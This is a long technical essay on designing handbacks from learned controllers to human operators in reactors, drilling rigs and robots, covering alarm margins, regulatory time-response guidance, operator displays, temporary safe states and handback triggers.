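| Alarm | Time available | Margin over 13 minutes | Peak temperature | Fastest heating that still leaves 13 minutes |
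|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 °C | 14 min | 1 min | 94.5 °C | 0.54 °C a minute |
| 85 °C | 20 min | 7 min | 91.5 °C | 0.77 °C a minute |
| 82 °C | 26 min | 13 min | 88.5 °C | 1.0 °C a minute |

As the last column shows, a margin applies only to one particular fault. If d jumped to 0.8 instead of 0.5, the 85 °C alarm would leave 12.5 minutes, which is half a minute too few. Above 0.8, even full cooling cannot cancel the heat, so extra time to open the valve does not help and the operator needs another way to stop the reaction.

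A controller can also fail in worse ways than freezing its output. If it closed the valve while d was 0.5, the reactor would trip in under nine minutes, so no temperature alarm could give the operator 13 minutes. The designer then has to either extend the time with an automatic action, which is the purpose of a temporary safe state, or stop relying on the operator to handle that fault.

The estimates for noticing and acting may also be unreliable. NRC (2016), the chapter on human factors in the regulator's review plan for nuclear plants, shows how many steps a short instruction can involve. To "start Pump A", an operator has to open the right display, find the pump, check that it is the right one and is ready to start, open its controls, select "on", confirm, and verify that the pump is running. Meanwhile, the operator may be keeping a log, briefing colleagues or answering calls.

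The operator may be away when an alarm sounds, and a one-minute allowance for noticing it doesn't account for that. At one plant the NRC describes, the leader of the fire brigade was away taking a drug test when a fire started. Staff had been hearing that anyone who failed to finish a test on time would count as unfit for duty, so the leader stayed, and the brigade responded without a leader for about 30 minutes.

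### What nuclear regulators accept as enough

One minute is obviously a thin margin, but it is less obvious how much time would be ample. The most detailed guidance on the question is NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (October 2007), which covers what operators do by hand outside the control room after a fire, such as turning a valve to keep the reactor in a safe shutdown. It does not apply to a handback in a control room, but its reasoning carries over well.

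The guidance distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that completes an action within the time available on one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. An action is reliable only if different crews complete it repeatedly, with a high success rate, under the varying conditions they might actually meet. Suppliers are most likely to offer a single successful demonstration of a handback, which shows only that the handback is feasible.

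To establish reliability, an analyst uses the plant's behaviour to work out how much time is available, times a crew doing the job, and compares the two. The analyst then adds time for whatever the demonstration left out. The NRC gives the examples of a locked door, a stiff handwheel, an erratic radio, and people getting in each other's way. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure. In a control-room handback, similar delays might come from a slow display, a second alarm, or an operator who is on the phone.

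Under the guidance, demonstrations should also reflect the plant's usual crews and equipment. Plant staff should pick the crew at random rather than from those most recently trained, and if the plant's handwheels tend to be stiff, nobody should loosen one beforehand.

How much time to add is a matter of judgement. In 2004, while the NRC was drafting a rule on these actions, a panel of experts met twice to estimate the effect of such complications. Their results suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover them. The NRC later dropped the rule but published the panel's work as an example of how to approach the problem, stating that analysts need not always show a factor of two.

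In the example, doubling the 13 minutes to 26 would require the alarm to sound at 82 °C, only two degrees above the normal running temperature. Ordinary fluctuations could set it off, and a crew that hears an alarm every shift will learn to ignore it. Making the alarm sound earlier is the simplest way to gain time, but it can make operators less reliable at noticing a problem, which is the first part of the time required.

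The 2016 review plan also accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible error, where "credible" means plausible given operating experience and an analysis of human reliability. Suppose the operator of the example reactor opens the wrong valve. The lack of any effect should be visible after four minutes. The operator takes one more minute to notice it and two more to open the right valve. Recovery therefore takes seven minutes, which equals the margin that the 85 °C alarm provides.

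In the final test, the NRC requires that each crew's performance time plus the margin be less than the time available. Here the 13 minutes of performance time and the 7-minute margin equal the 20 minutes available, so the current alarm setting fails. An alarm at 84 °C would pass with two minutes to spare. Setting the margin this way has an advantage over using a fixed multiple, because the designer must name an error and work out how the operator would discover it. But it allows for only one error, and an operator who has misunderstood the situation may make several in a row.

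In the final test, every crew carries out the action in real time in a full simulator of the plant, and their average time must be no longer than the earlier estimate. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the regulator looks more closely, and applicants should check their early estimates by at least two methods. Every margin in the example would get this closer look, since the climb from 80 °C to the trip takes only 30 minutes. If the crews fail the test, the applicant has to change the design or the strategy, and should consider automating the action.

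Testing every crew avoids a weakness of calculations that use the median response time. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a margin calculated from the total time window, the delay before the operators receive a cue, the median response time and the time to carry out the action. Half of all responses are slower than the median, so a positive margin is weak evidence that the slowest crew, which may be the one on shift, will act in time.

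The time available is an estimate as well. Analysts used to calculate it with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but an NRC report on three cases of operator action used a realistic simulation of the plant, in line with newer standards for risk assessment. In one case, operators had to start the auxiliary feedwater pumps by hand after a small or medium coolant leak. Realistic simulation can show that operators have more time than the pessimistic estimate suggested. With a learned controller, however, the estimate depends on what the simulation assumes the controller does before the operator takes over. In the example reactor, assuming that the controller leaves the valve alone can give a very different time from assuming that it closes the valve.

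US nuclear practice also uses these comparisons to decide which actions to assign to people. Under the American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), designers could take credit for an operator's action in the safety analysis only if the plant's design gave the operator at least a minimum interval. Otherwise, they had to automate the action or change the design. The minimum intervals were meant for testing plant designs, not for measuring how fast operators work, so they are unsuitable for training manuals.

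The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time limits on manual actions. The ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024. Tracking is useful for a plant with a learned controller, because retraining the controller may change how the plant behaves in the minutes before a handback, and the old calculation would then no longer apply.

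### What an alarm response is worth

In process plants, the same question becomes how much risk reduction a designer may claim for an operator who responds to an alarm. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, presented at a 2013 process safety congress, found that some companies allowed designers to claim none, while others allowed a hundredfold reduction.

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), consultants at the Process Improvement Institute, defend counting an operator's response as an independent protection layer (IPL), in the sense used in IEC 61511. They argue that many companies are too reluctant to rely on people. An operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, and instruments also fail. But they attach conditions, and a typical handback has trouble meeting several of them.

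The operator gets a one-in-ten chance of failure without further calculation only if all four of these statements are false:

- the operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- the operator has no explicit criteria and instructions for the response;
- the response involves several people;
- the operator gets no feedback on whether the action is working.

If any of them is true, the plant has to support the figure with a calculation or with data from its own site.

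In the example reactor, the cooling needs four minutes, so the operator has to open the valve by the time the temperature reaches 93 °C. An alarm at 88 °C leaves ten minutes to do this, which fails the test in the first statement. An alarm at 85 °C leaves 16 minutes, one more than the test requires.

Bridges and colleagues have a second, stricter rule of thumb. They usually want the maximum time allowed for the operator's response to be no more than half the process safety time, their term for the time available. They also want it to be longer than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and longer than 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. If the alarm sounds at 88 °C, the process takes 14 minutes to reach 95 °C, so the operator is allowed seven minutes but needs nine. If it sounds at 85 °C, the operator is allowed ten minutes, which is enough.

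But ten minutes is less than 15, so the response at 85 °C would need further evidence. To satisfy both rules without that evidence, a designer would need at least 30 minutes between the alarm and the limit. In the example reactor, that would mean setting the alarm at the normal running temperature. The plant would therefore have to prove the one-in-ten figure that the earlier risk estimate assumed for this operator.

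Engineers do not all measure the available time over the same interval, which changes the result. An article on a refinery steam system in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) defines process safety time as the time to the trip plus the time that the automatic protection then has to respond. That definition suits trip calculations, but an operator who is supposed to prevent the trip has only the time between the alarm and the trip. A designer who used the longer figure would overstate the operator's time.

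The second statement on the list, about instructions, is the hardest for a learned controller. The controller hands back control in situations it cannot handle, and often nobody foresaw these well enough to write a procedure for them. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide for each alarm that gives, in order, the immediate action and the steps for checking that the alarm is real, finding and fixing the cause, and fixing or bypassing the problem. Such a guide can still help when the cause is unknown. For the example reactor, "open the cooling valve fully, then find out why" works for almost any source of extra heat. A fixed first action would be poor advice for a drilling rig, where the right first action depends on the operation in progress.

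They also refuse credit for an operator who caused the problem, because whatever led to the error (fatigue, distraction, a misunderstanding) is probably still there. This affects handbacks that the operator starts. If an operator takes over the reactor without good reason and sets the valve wrongly, the designer cannot count on the same operator to answer the temperature alarm ten minutes later, so the safeguard has to be another person or the trip.

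### Taking over after a long time watching

Timed demonstrations don't show how operators perform when caught by surprise, because a crew that walks into a simulator knows that something is about to happen. If Bainbridge's argument is right, an operator who has watched a learned controller run smoothly for six hours will take over more slowly and clumsily than that crew.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how the level of automation affects people's ability to take over when it fails. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, and the experimenters varied its share of the decision-making from none to all. Then the system failed and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working manually. They had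 taken in the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but they understood less of what those facts meant. This loss of understanding was smaller among participants who had kept some part in the decisions.

The experiment explains why correct readings on a screen may not help an operator enough. The operator can read 85 °C and 60% but does not know that a valve at 60% is wrong for a reactor heating at this rate. Someone who had been controlling the valve by hand would already know this.

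Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that as automation did more, routine performance improved and, less consistently, people's workload fell. When the automation failed, however, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

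A learned controller that commands a valve is well past that boundary, while software in advisory mode is close to it. The analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it supports the direction of the effect but does not show how many minutes a designer should add. Laboratory tasks are also shorter and simpler than running a plant. Experienced operators might cope better than the participants, who have usually had hours of practice instead of years, but long, uneventful night shifts could also make operators slower to respond than people in a short laboratory session.

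The NRC's review plan warns that too little work can make operators inattentive, especially in highly automated plants where they mainly monitor, and that tasks can then be done late or not at all. It says operators perform best when they have neither too much nor too little to do. A company that installs a learned controller and cuts the crew to match may leave the remaining operators with too little work for months and then far too much for a quarter of an hour.

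Researchers have measured takeover times far more often in cars than in industrial plants. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Average takeover times were typically a few seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, if the request came as a sound or vibration, or if the situation was more urgent. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer.

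Some of this applies to control rooms too. A takeover request should make a sound, and an operator reading something else will be slower to respond. If takeover times vary as much in plants, the average would be least informative about the slow, difficult takeovers that worry designers most.

Takeover times measured in cars do not transfer to industrial plants. In a car, the measurement usually ends when the driver first steers or brakes. In the example reactor, it would end when the operator first touched the valve control, before anyone knew whether the response was right. Drivers can see most of the problem through the windscreen and the car responds almost at once, whereas a plant operator has to infer the problem from instruments, some of which may be wrong, and then wait minutes to find out whether the action worked. Urgency also makes drivers respond faster without making them better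 informed. An operator who hurried to return the valve to its familiar 60% would have a short takeover time even if that setting was wrong.

A sensible designer would treat the effect of passive monitoring as an uncertainty that a demonstration with a fresh crew does not test. In a hypothetical case where passive monitoring lengthens diagnosis from six minutes to nine, the 88 °C alarm would leave the operator two minutes short, and the margin at 85 °C would shrink from seven minutes to four.

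### What the operator has to see

If a better display cut diagnosis from six minutes to three, the margin at 88 °C would grow from one minute to four without any change to the plant. Information at the handback is useful to the extent that it saves the operator time or prevents a wrong action, and designers can use that test to decide what to put on the screen.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight across many fields, distinguishes three tasks an overseer might have, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detecting errors in its output, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Even taking over, the least demanding, requires enough awareness of the situation to transfer control safely.

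In a plant, that ranking makes takeover look easier than it is. An operator who receives a handback request also has to judge whether the controller has diagnosed the problem correctly, which is error detection under time pressure. For example, if a valve has stuck at 60% while the controller is commanding 85%, the controller may report an abnormal reaction when the fault is in the valve.

The table lists six things the operator needs at handback. In this example, the learned controller has left the valve at 60%, d is 0.5 °C a minute, and the alarm has just sounded at 85 °C.

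| What the operator needs to know | What the screen shows for the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Plant state and trend | 85 °C, rising 0.5 °C a minute; valve measured at 60% |
| What the controller was doing, and why | Commanded 60% throughout the last ten minutes; its estimate of extra heat was zero |
| How uncertain it is | Its estimate disagrees with the measured trend, which implies extra heat of 0.5 °C a minute |
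| What has failed | The controller is not responding to the temperature; the valve and both thermometers check as healthy |
| Who holds control | Learned controller; the operator has not yet taken the valve |
| Time left | 16 minutes to open the valve, 20 to the trip, at the present rate |

The basic control system should calculate most of these entries independently of the learned controller. With the valve at 60%, the reactor formula gives the extra heat directly from the temperature trend, so the screen can show that the learned controller's estimate is wrong. If the learned controller supplied the whole display, its mistake would appear in every row and the rows would agree with one another.

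The screen needs to show both the time until the temperature reaches 95 °C and the time left to act. If it shows only the first, the operator may think all 20 minutes are available, although any action after the sixteenth comes too late. Both numbers are calculated from the present rate of heating. If the extra heat rose to 0.8 °C a minute just after the alarm, the time left to act would fall from 16 minutes to 8.5, so the screen has to update continuously and state the assumptions behind the numbers. A sudden drop in the time shown is alarming, but less dangerous than leaving the operator with an outdated countdown.

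The row for who holds control has to show the state that the equipment reports, because this is the row that went wrong at Arkansas.

The other rows are much harder to fill in for drilling, because much of what happens in a well is estimated instead of measured. *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems* (2026), by Rodica Mihai of NORCE and her co-authors, works through three hypothetical scenarios, which Havtil summarises. They show how an incident could develop, but not how often incidents happen.

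In the first, an autonomous system makes drilling decisions in real time from uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight into it to intervene in time because it doesn't show how uncertain its estimates are. A driller who sees only the chosen drilling speed can't tell whether it is a guess, and has no reason to pay closer attention until the well reacts. If the screen showed the estimates becoming less certain, the driller could start diagnosing the problem before any alarm. Starting earlier would help more than diagnosing faster after the alarm.

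The second concerns managed pressure drilling, in which surface equipment adjusts the pressure in the well during drilling. An AI system controls the adjustments and an operator supervises. If the operator cannot see enough of the basis for the system's decisions, they become less aware of the situation. Similarly, a steady temperature in the example reactor can hide a valve that is moving closer to its limit. An operator who sees the result of the controller's decisions but not their basis will see no sign of trouble until the controller can no longer compensate.

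In the third scenario, a language model helps plan the well. The plan contains errors, and the model's users misunderstand its limits and misapply it. A handback screen can do less about this, because the error enters hours or weeks before anyone needs to take over. The scenario still suggests one addition to the table, which is to show the operator the source of any setpoint or limit taken from a generated plan. Otherwise, a correct controller following a wrong plan looks exactly like a faulty one.

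The rig's information is also spread across several companies' systems. According to Havtil, Mihai points out that two systems built on different data and models may assess the same situation differently, and asks how to detect and flag such differences automatically. During a handback, the flag is probably more useful to the operator than either assessment, because it shows what to check first. If two systems give different pressures for the bottom of the well, for example, an operator who sees only the more reassuring figure may not check it at all.

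### How much explanation is too much

Some research seems to favor giving operators as much explanation as the system can provide. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require transparency, explanations and information about uncertainty, and the drilling professionals Holen and colleagues interviewed wanted to understand the calculations behind their automation. Gaube and colleagues also warn that a system that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

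The objection to explanations is that they take time to read, and the operator has very little. If an explanation takes two minutes to read, then with the alarm at 88 °C it turns a one-minute margin into a one-minute shortfall, unless it shortens the rest of the diagnosis by more than a minute. Attending to a screen can also keep the operator from acting. According to the NRC, high workload delays tasks or causes people to miss them, and even a crew that keeps up has little reserve if something else goes wrong. Even a brief distraction that adds hardly any work can interfere with the main task.

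Mihai concludes that systems have to limit information so that it improves awareness, and that the right information depends on the role. Equipment operators need to see uncertainty and actions, while supervisors need to understand the systems' limitations. That is good advice, but it leaves open how much information is too much, and on a small crew one person may hold both roles.

Much of the conflict disappears if operators get some of the explanation before the alarm. During long quiet periods, when they have too little to do, they can learn what the controller generally does, which measurements it relies on and where it tends to perform poorly. At the handback itself, the six rows of the table are probably close to the most an operator can take in. Bridges and colleagues recommend keeping the troubleshooting guide one click away, and note that many companies already do this.

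An explanation of why the controller acted as it did can mislead the operator, because the reason comes from the model that has just failed. "Valve held at 60% because estimated extra heat is zero" is short and true, and it identifies the fault, but an operator in a hurry may conclude that the reactor has no extra heat. Showing the measured trend beside the explanation makes the contradiction visible.

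A designer can settle much of this by experiment at the plant. After a long period of monitoring, operators would take over during the same simulated fault with and without the explanation, and the designer would compare how long they took and what they did with the valve. If the explanation makes them slower and no more accurate, it belongs on another screen.

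## Choosing a temporary safe state for the plant

Automatically slowing the heating in the example reactor can give the operator far more extra time than a better display can. It puts the plant into a temporary safe state, a condition in which it can remain safely for a known, limited time while the operator takes over. But a condition that is safe in one phase of operation may be dangerous in the next.

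### Safe mode management in drilling

In drilling, the automatic actions that produce such a state are called safe mode management. In March 2021, Eric Cayeux and colleagues from NORCE, National Oilwell Varco (a rig equipment maker) and Sekal (a software company) presented *A Technical Approach to Safe Mode Management* at a drilling conference. The session programme described it as the first discussion of a technical approach to the problem. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, a journal article the NORCE team published in February 2021, gives the fullest open description of the method. It explains the method's structure but does not list the safe actions for each phase. Its simulator examples concern how the system chooses its next drilling step, so they are not evidence that drillers take over more safely.

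Safe mode management can start when an automatic function fails, the connection to an outside application is lost, hardware fails, or an attempt to recover from a problem in the well is unsuccessful. For example, if the pipe catches on something as the rig lifts it and the load on the hook climbs too high, NORCE's system first moves the pipe the other way. It then tries to clean the hole by moving the pipe up and down while pumping and rotating. If the load is still erratic or excessive, the system ends the recovery attempt and enters safe mode.

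Two software modules produce the response. One continuously tracks the process and the current operation, and the other selects what the machines should do if something fails in that context. The tracking has to run before anything fails, because the same fault calls for different actions in different phases. The resulting state should not immediately make conditions in the well worse, but it does not have to solve the problem.

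DWIS calls for the state to last at least a few tens of seconds, because the driller may have been barely aware of the situation beforehand. It gives no calculation for this figure, which is short. The operators at Arkansas Nuclear One could not work out what was happening in the 38 seconds they had. A driller who is already at the controls might halt a bad movement in that time but would probably not diagnose its cause. Tens of seconds is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the designer still has to calculate how long the state lasts in each phase and compare that with the time the driller needs.

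The rig's own control system carries out these actions, because an outside application could not send commands if the failure were a lost connection. The NORCE team also puts the function there so that the rig reacts to faults and lost communication as fast as possible. Under DWIS's *Requirements for a Drilling and Wells Interoperability Standard*, the interface must include a way to detect lost contact between the two sides, and the rig side then runs the safe-mode procedures. The standard excludes protection settings that need updating more than once a second, because they would require tight integration of the outside application into the rig's system.

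This arrangement can leave the rig with outdated settings. The outside application may calculate how fast the pipe can safely move, and it can send such settings to the rig through the DWIS interface. Once the connection is lost, the rig has only the last settings it received, which might be fine for a minute but wrong after ten, when the drilling fluid has thickened. One remedy is to give each setting an expiry time, after which the rig uses a more cautious default. Rigs also differ in the protective functions they support, so an application's supplier cannot assume the same safe state on every rig.

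Disconnecting the autonomous controller is a weaker safeguard on its own. The patent *Automated drilling controller including safety logic* describes a switch that disconnects the algorithms from the rig control system when communication with them fails. The switch keeps bad commands from reaching the rig, but someone still has to decide what the pumps, rotation and hoist should do after it opens.

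### What stopping does to a well

Pressing a stop button may not make a drilling rig safe, because the fluid pressure in the open hole has to stay within a certain range. If it falls too low, fluids flow in from the rock or the hole collapses, and if it rises too high, the rock fractures. Pumping, rotating and moving the pipe all affect that pressure. They also affect how well the fluid carries away cuttings (rock broken off by the bit) and whether the pipe gets stuck.

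Stopping the pumps lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, because the friction of the moving fluid no longer adds to it. If the pumps slow down too abruptly, the pressure can drop far enough to let fluid in from the rock. Once the drilling fluid is still, it sets into a gel, which helps at first by holding the cuttings in suspension. But the gel strengthens over time, and breaking it can cause a pressure surge that fractures the rock. NORCE's system therefore calculates a minimum wait after the first change in flow before the pumps may speed up again. A driller who takes over a well with its pumps off faces a delicate restart, which gets harder the longer the pumps have been off.

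Reducing the flow may be better than stopping it. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* describes a system that immediately slows the pumps to a preset rate when the pressure suggests that debris has blocked the space around the pipe, then observes how the well responds. It stops the pumps completely only if the blockage prevents any circulation.

Rotating the pipe helps to break the gel and makes the pipe less likely to stick to the wall of the hole, where the pressure difference between the well and a porous rock can pin it. When rotation stops, friction can trap twist in the pipe, which then has to be unwound. Rotation should still stop if the torque exceeds its limit, because further turning could break the pipe. NORCE's system then stops the rotation immediately, unwinds the pipe and lifts the bit off the bottom.

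Stopping the hoist gradually has little effect on the pressure. However, a stationary pipe may stick, and on a floating rig the waves may keep moving it. Restarting the pipe's movement also requires more care if the pumps are off, because the safe speed then depends on how long the fluid has been gelling.

The table applies this reasoning to four phases. The waiting states are illustrations based on the NORCE team's account of how a well behaves, not procedures to follow on a rig.

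| Operating phase | If everything stops | A more suitable waiting state | What limits the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling ahead | Cuttings stay in the hole, the fluid gels and the pipe may stick | Bit slightly off the bottom, with pumps and rotation still running | The open rock stays unprotected for longer |
| Restarting the pumps | The partly broken gel sets again | Pumps held at their present rate | Low flow may not clear the cuttings |
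| Moving pipe with the pumps off | An abrupt halt disturbs the pressure, and a still pipe may stick | Gradual halt, then slow rotation if the rig allows it | The gel strengthens |
| Adding a length of pipe | Little changes, because the pumps and rotation are already off | Pipe left hanging in the wedges that hold it at the rig floor | The gel strengthens and the pipe may stick |

Stopping is the right response to an influx, which is a flow of fluid from the rock into the well. OEDigital's *Automated Well Control System Tested* describes a system that the Aberdeen company Safe Influx tried on a 40-year-old land rig. When the system detects an influx, it moves the pipe to a position where the blowout preventer, a set of heavy valves at the top of the well, can close around it. It then stops the pumps, stops the rotation and closes the preventer. *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate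 automated well control* (Atchison and Dunphy, 2024) describes building the same kind of sequence into a rig control system and testing it on simulators and a fully equipped test rig. Atchison works for Safe Influx, so these are a vendor's accounts of its own trials. They are reasonable evidence that a rig can carry out a safe sequence by itself, but not of how often it would select the right one during ordinary drilling.

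NORCE's autonomous drilling system does not cover influxes. On a rig with both systems, the pumps might need to keep running after a lost connection but stop during an influx. If both happened at once, the influx should take priority, because continuing to pump with the preventer open gives the fluid more time to enter. The context-tracking module could apply that rule only if it recognised the influx, so misreading the context is one of the more serious ways safe mode management can fail.

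### A robot that returns to its last safe state

Stopping is simpler for a robot that tightens bolts. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues built a remotely operated robot arm for joining pipes in hazardous facilities (*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, 2025). Software called the supervisor takes the arm through six steps: approaching the bolt, locating it, fitting the driver onto it, tightening it, easing off slightly to free the driver, and backing away. After each step, the operator checks the result and either approves the next step or repeats the last one.

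If the operator or the system notices a fault, the supervisor returns the arm to the last known safe state. The operator can then retry the step or take manual control with a hand-held device that transmits the forces the arm encounters. The supervisor also brings the arm to a safe state before any switch of control. If communication fails, the arm keeps following the last position command it received.

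Holding the last position is safer because the arm is built to yield when it meets resistance. The researchers had the arm try to fit the driver onto a misaligned bolt 20 times with this feature on and 20 times with rigid control. The peak contact force averaged about 50 newtons with the yielding arm and 163 with the rigid one, and the rigid arm set off its safety stop every time. If a rigid arm lost communication while pressing on a misaligned bolt, holding its position might not be safe.

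They also tested the manual recovery. With the motor that turns the bolt assumed to have failed, one experienced, trained operator tried to tighten the bolt by moving the whole arm and succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. In the other attempt, the arm collided with itself without the operator realising, although its posture was on the screen. The camera system that would normally locate the bolt was simulated. The results show that a prepared person can finish the job under manual control, but they give little evidence of how well someone would do if they had to take over unexpectedly.

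Going back to the last safe state works for the robot arm because it can retreat from a bolt and approach it again under the same conditions. A well cannot return to its state of ten minutes ago, because the fluid may have gelled and the cuttings may have moved since then. Even for the robot, the reliability of the last safe state depends on the measurements used to identify it. Pagliara and colleagues note that a step is judged complete from torque and the operator's view, so the supervisor can accept a joint that would fail a more thorough inspection.

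### Choosing a state for the example reactor

A chemical reactor can still need cooling after its feed of raw material stops, because the material already in the vessel continues to react and give off heat. A nuclear reactor has a similar problem, because radioactive decay gives off heat after the chain reaction ends.

The designer should start by listing the operating phases, including the rare ones. *Abnormal Modes of Operation*, a paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes accident scenarios and remedies specific to start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Most of those scenarios start with a human error, which is a good reason not to give an operator a long list of urgent tasks during one.

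Each phase needs its own safe actions. Suppose the example reactor has a continuous feed that the basic control system can shut off. In steady production, the safe actions might be to open the cooling valve to 80% and stop the feed. During start-up, the vessel may hold material that has not yet begun to react, and strong cooling would only delay the reaction, so it might be better to stop the feed and hold the temperature steady. During shutdown, the feed is already off, so only the cooling is left to manage.

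The basic control system carries out these actions, for the same reason that the rig control system does in drilling. At least one of these actions should work even if the part that caused the trouble does not. If the cooling valve is stuck at 60%, a command to open it further has no effect, but stopping the feed still helps.

The next step is to calculate how long the state lasts. Take the earlier fault, in which the extra heat release d is 0.5 °C a minute and the valve stays at 60%. When the temperature reaches 88 °C, the basic control system opens the valve to 80%. The rate of heating falls to

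0.5 + 0.02 × (60 − 80) = 0.1 °C a minute

The temperature now takes 70 minutes instead of 14 to rise the remaining 7 °C before the trip. If d is 0.7, the temperature rises by 0.3 °C a minute and the state lasts only 23 minutes.

Those figures assume that the extra cooling works immediately. With the four-minute delay from the earlier time estimates, the reactor first keeps heating at the old rate, which uses up part of the 7 °C.

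| Extra heat d (°C a minute) | Rise with the valve at 80% (°C a minute) | Time from 88 °C to the trip | With a four-minute cooling delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 70 min | 54 min |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 23 min | 18 min |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 17.5 min | 13.5 min |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 12 min | 9 min |

The operator needs 13 minutes. With the delay included, the safe state provides at least 13 minutes for any d up to about 0.8, but at least 26 minutes only for d up to about 0.6. The plant cannot wait 54 minutes under most of the faults in the table, so the specification should state the range of d along with the hold time.

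Opening the valve fully as the automatic safe state could overcool the reactor. With d at 0.5, it would cool the reactor by 0.3 °C a minute, bringing it back to 80 °C in about 27 minutes and then below. An operator who opens the valve fully, as the troubleshooting guide in the earlier example advises, can watch the temperature and close the valve again, but an automatic state may have to last with nobody watching. Too much cooling is dangerous if the feed is still running.

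The danger comes from unreacted material. A reaction usually slows down as it gets colder, but the feed keeps arriving at the same rate. If the feed supplies 10 kg a minute and the cooled reaction uses only 8, the vessel contains an extra 60 kg of unreacted material after half an hour. If the temperature then recovers, the reaction speeds up with far more material available than usual. It may release heat faster than cooling can remove it, even with the valve fully open, in which case the safe state will have delayed the accident and made it worse.

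Stopping the feed limits the unreacted material to what is already in the vessel. The heat release should then fall as that material is used up, and if it does, the plant could stay in this state longer than the table suggests. But if unreacted material had been building up before the alarm, the heat release could keep rising, and the times in the table would be too long.

As the reaction dies down, holding the valve at 80% will cool the reactor too much, so the safe state also needs a lower temperature limit. When the temperature has fallen back to 80 °C, the basic control system can start adjusting the valve to maintain that temperature.

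The designer also has to define how the safe state ends. It should last until the operator takes manual control of the cooling valve, which should still be at 80% at that moment. The feed should stay off until the operator restarts it separately, so that taking over the cooling doesn't also bring back the raw material. The screen has to show that the feed is off, because an operator who doesn't know this may think a falling temperature means the original fault has gone.

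It can be unclear which company is responsible for these choices. In an audit of the oil company Equinor and the rig owner Transocean, Havtil recorded how they had divided the work on automated drilling control. The supplier assessed the technology's internal risk with a classification society, an independent body that checks equipment against technical standards. Transocean was to assess the operational risk. Choosing a safe state requires the supplier's knowledge of how the software behaves when it fails and the rig owner's knowledge of what the operation can tolerate. The contract also measured Transocean partly by speed and efficient use of the automation, which could encourage a crew to cut a cautious wait short.

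### If nobody responds

The operator may be away, ill or busy with another alarm. The DWIS definition of safe mode management includes a minimum duration but no next step if the driller has still not taken over when that time runs out, so the designer has to supply one.

Waiting is enough for the bolting robot because a half-tightened clamp is unlikely to get worse. The supervisor does not start a new step until the operator has approved the last one, so the arm stays where it is if the operator is absent.

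The reactor's safe state lasts only a limited time, so it needs a deadline for further automatic action, set early enough for that action to work. For example, the basic control system could call a second person if nobody acknowledges the takeover request within two minutes. It could also open the valve fully if the temperature reaches 92 °C and nobody has taken control. With the four-minute cooling delay, the temperature reaches that level 24 minutes after the alarm if d is 0.5, and 8 minutes after it if d is 0.7. In the faster case, the temperature peaks at about 93.2 °C and then falls slowly. If d is above 0.8, the reactor will still reach the safety trip unless stopping the feed has reduced the heat by then.

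Eight minutes is less than the 13 the operator needs, so the valve could open fully while a competent operator was still diagnosing the problem. That is acceptable here because the operator can still take over and close the valve. It would be much less acceptable if the automatic action were irreversible, such as dumping the vessel's contents. An irreversible action should trigger at the latest point when it is still certain to work.

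Acknowledging the request and taking control should be separate actions on the screen. Acknowledging it shows that an operator is present and may be leaving the plant alone on purpose. This helps with a problem from the hazard analysis, where the machine could not distinguish an operator who was deliberately waiting from one who was incapacitated. The acknowledgement can cancel the call to a second person, but it should not delay the action at 92 °C, because people sometimes acknowledge an alarm and then get distracted by the next one.

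A well may have no state that stays safe indefinitely. If the driller does not respond while the rig is circulating with the bit off the bottom, the control system can call other crew members and continue circulating for as long as the condition of the hole allows. As a last resort, it might stop the pumps and close the preventer, even though the pipe may then stick. Freeing a stuck pipe can take days and may fail, but an uncontrolled influx can kill people. The designer and the rig owner have to agree on these priorities beforehand and write them into the control system.

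## Deciding when the system must hand back control

A temporary safe state does little good if the plant enters it too late. The condition that starts a handback is called a trigger. Most plants need several triggers because each type misses some kinds of fault.

### Lost connections and bad measurements

The simplest trigger is a watchdog timer, a countdown that restarts whenever a message arrives from the controller. If it reaches zero, the basic control system treats the connection as lost and takes control of the valve. If the cooling valve in the example reactor closes when commands stop, and the extra heat release d is 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor heats by 1.7 °C a minute. Its temperature therefore rises by about 0.3 °C during a ten-second countdown and 3.4 °C during a two-minute countdown. If the countdown is too short, ordinary network delays will trigger a handover.

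A watchdog timer detects only when messages stop. A controller that has frozen internally but keeps sending the same command every second, such as "60%", restarts the timer each time. If every message includes the time of the underlying measurement, the basic control system can reject commands calculated from old data, though this check does not catch a wrong command calculated from fresh data.

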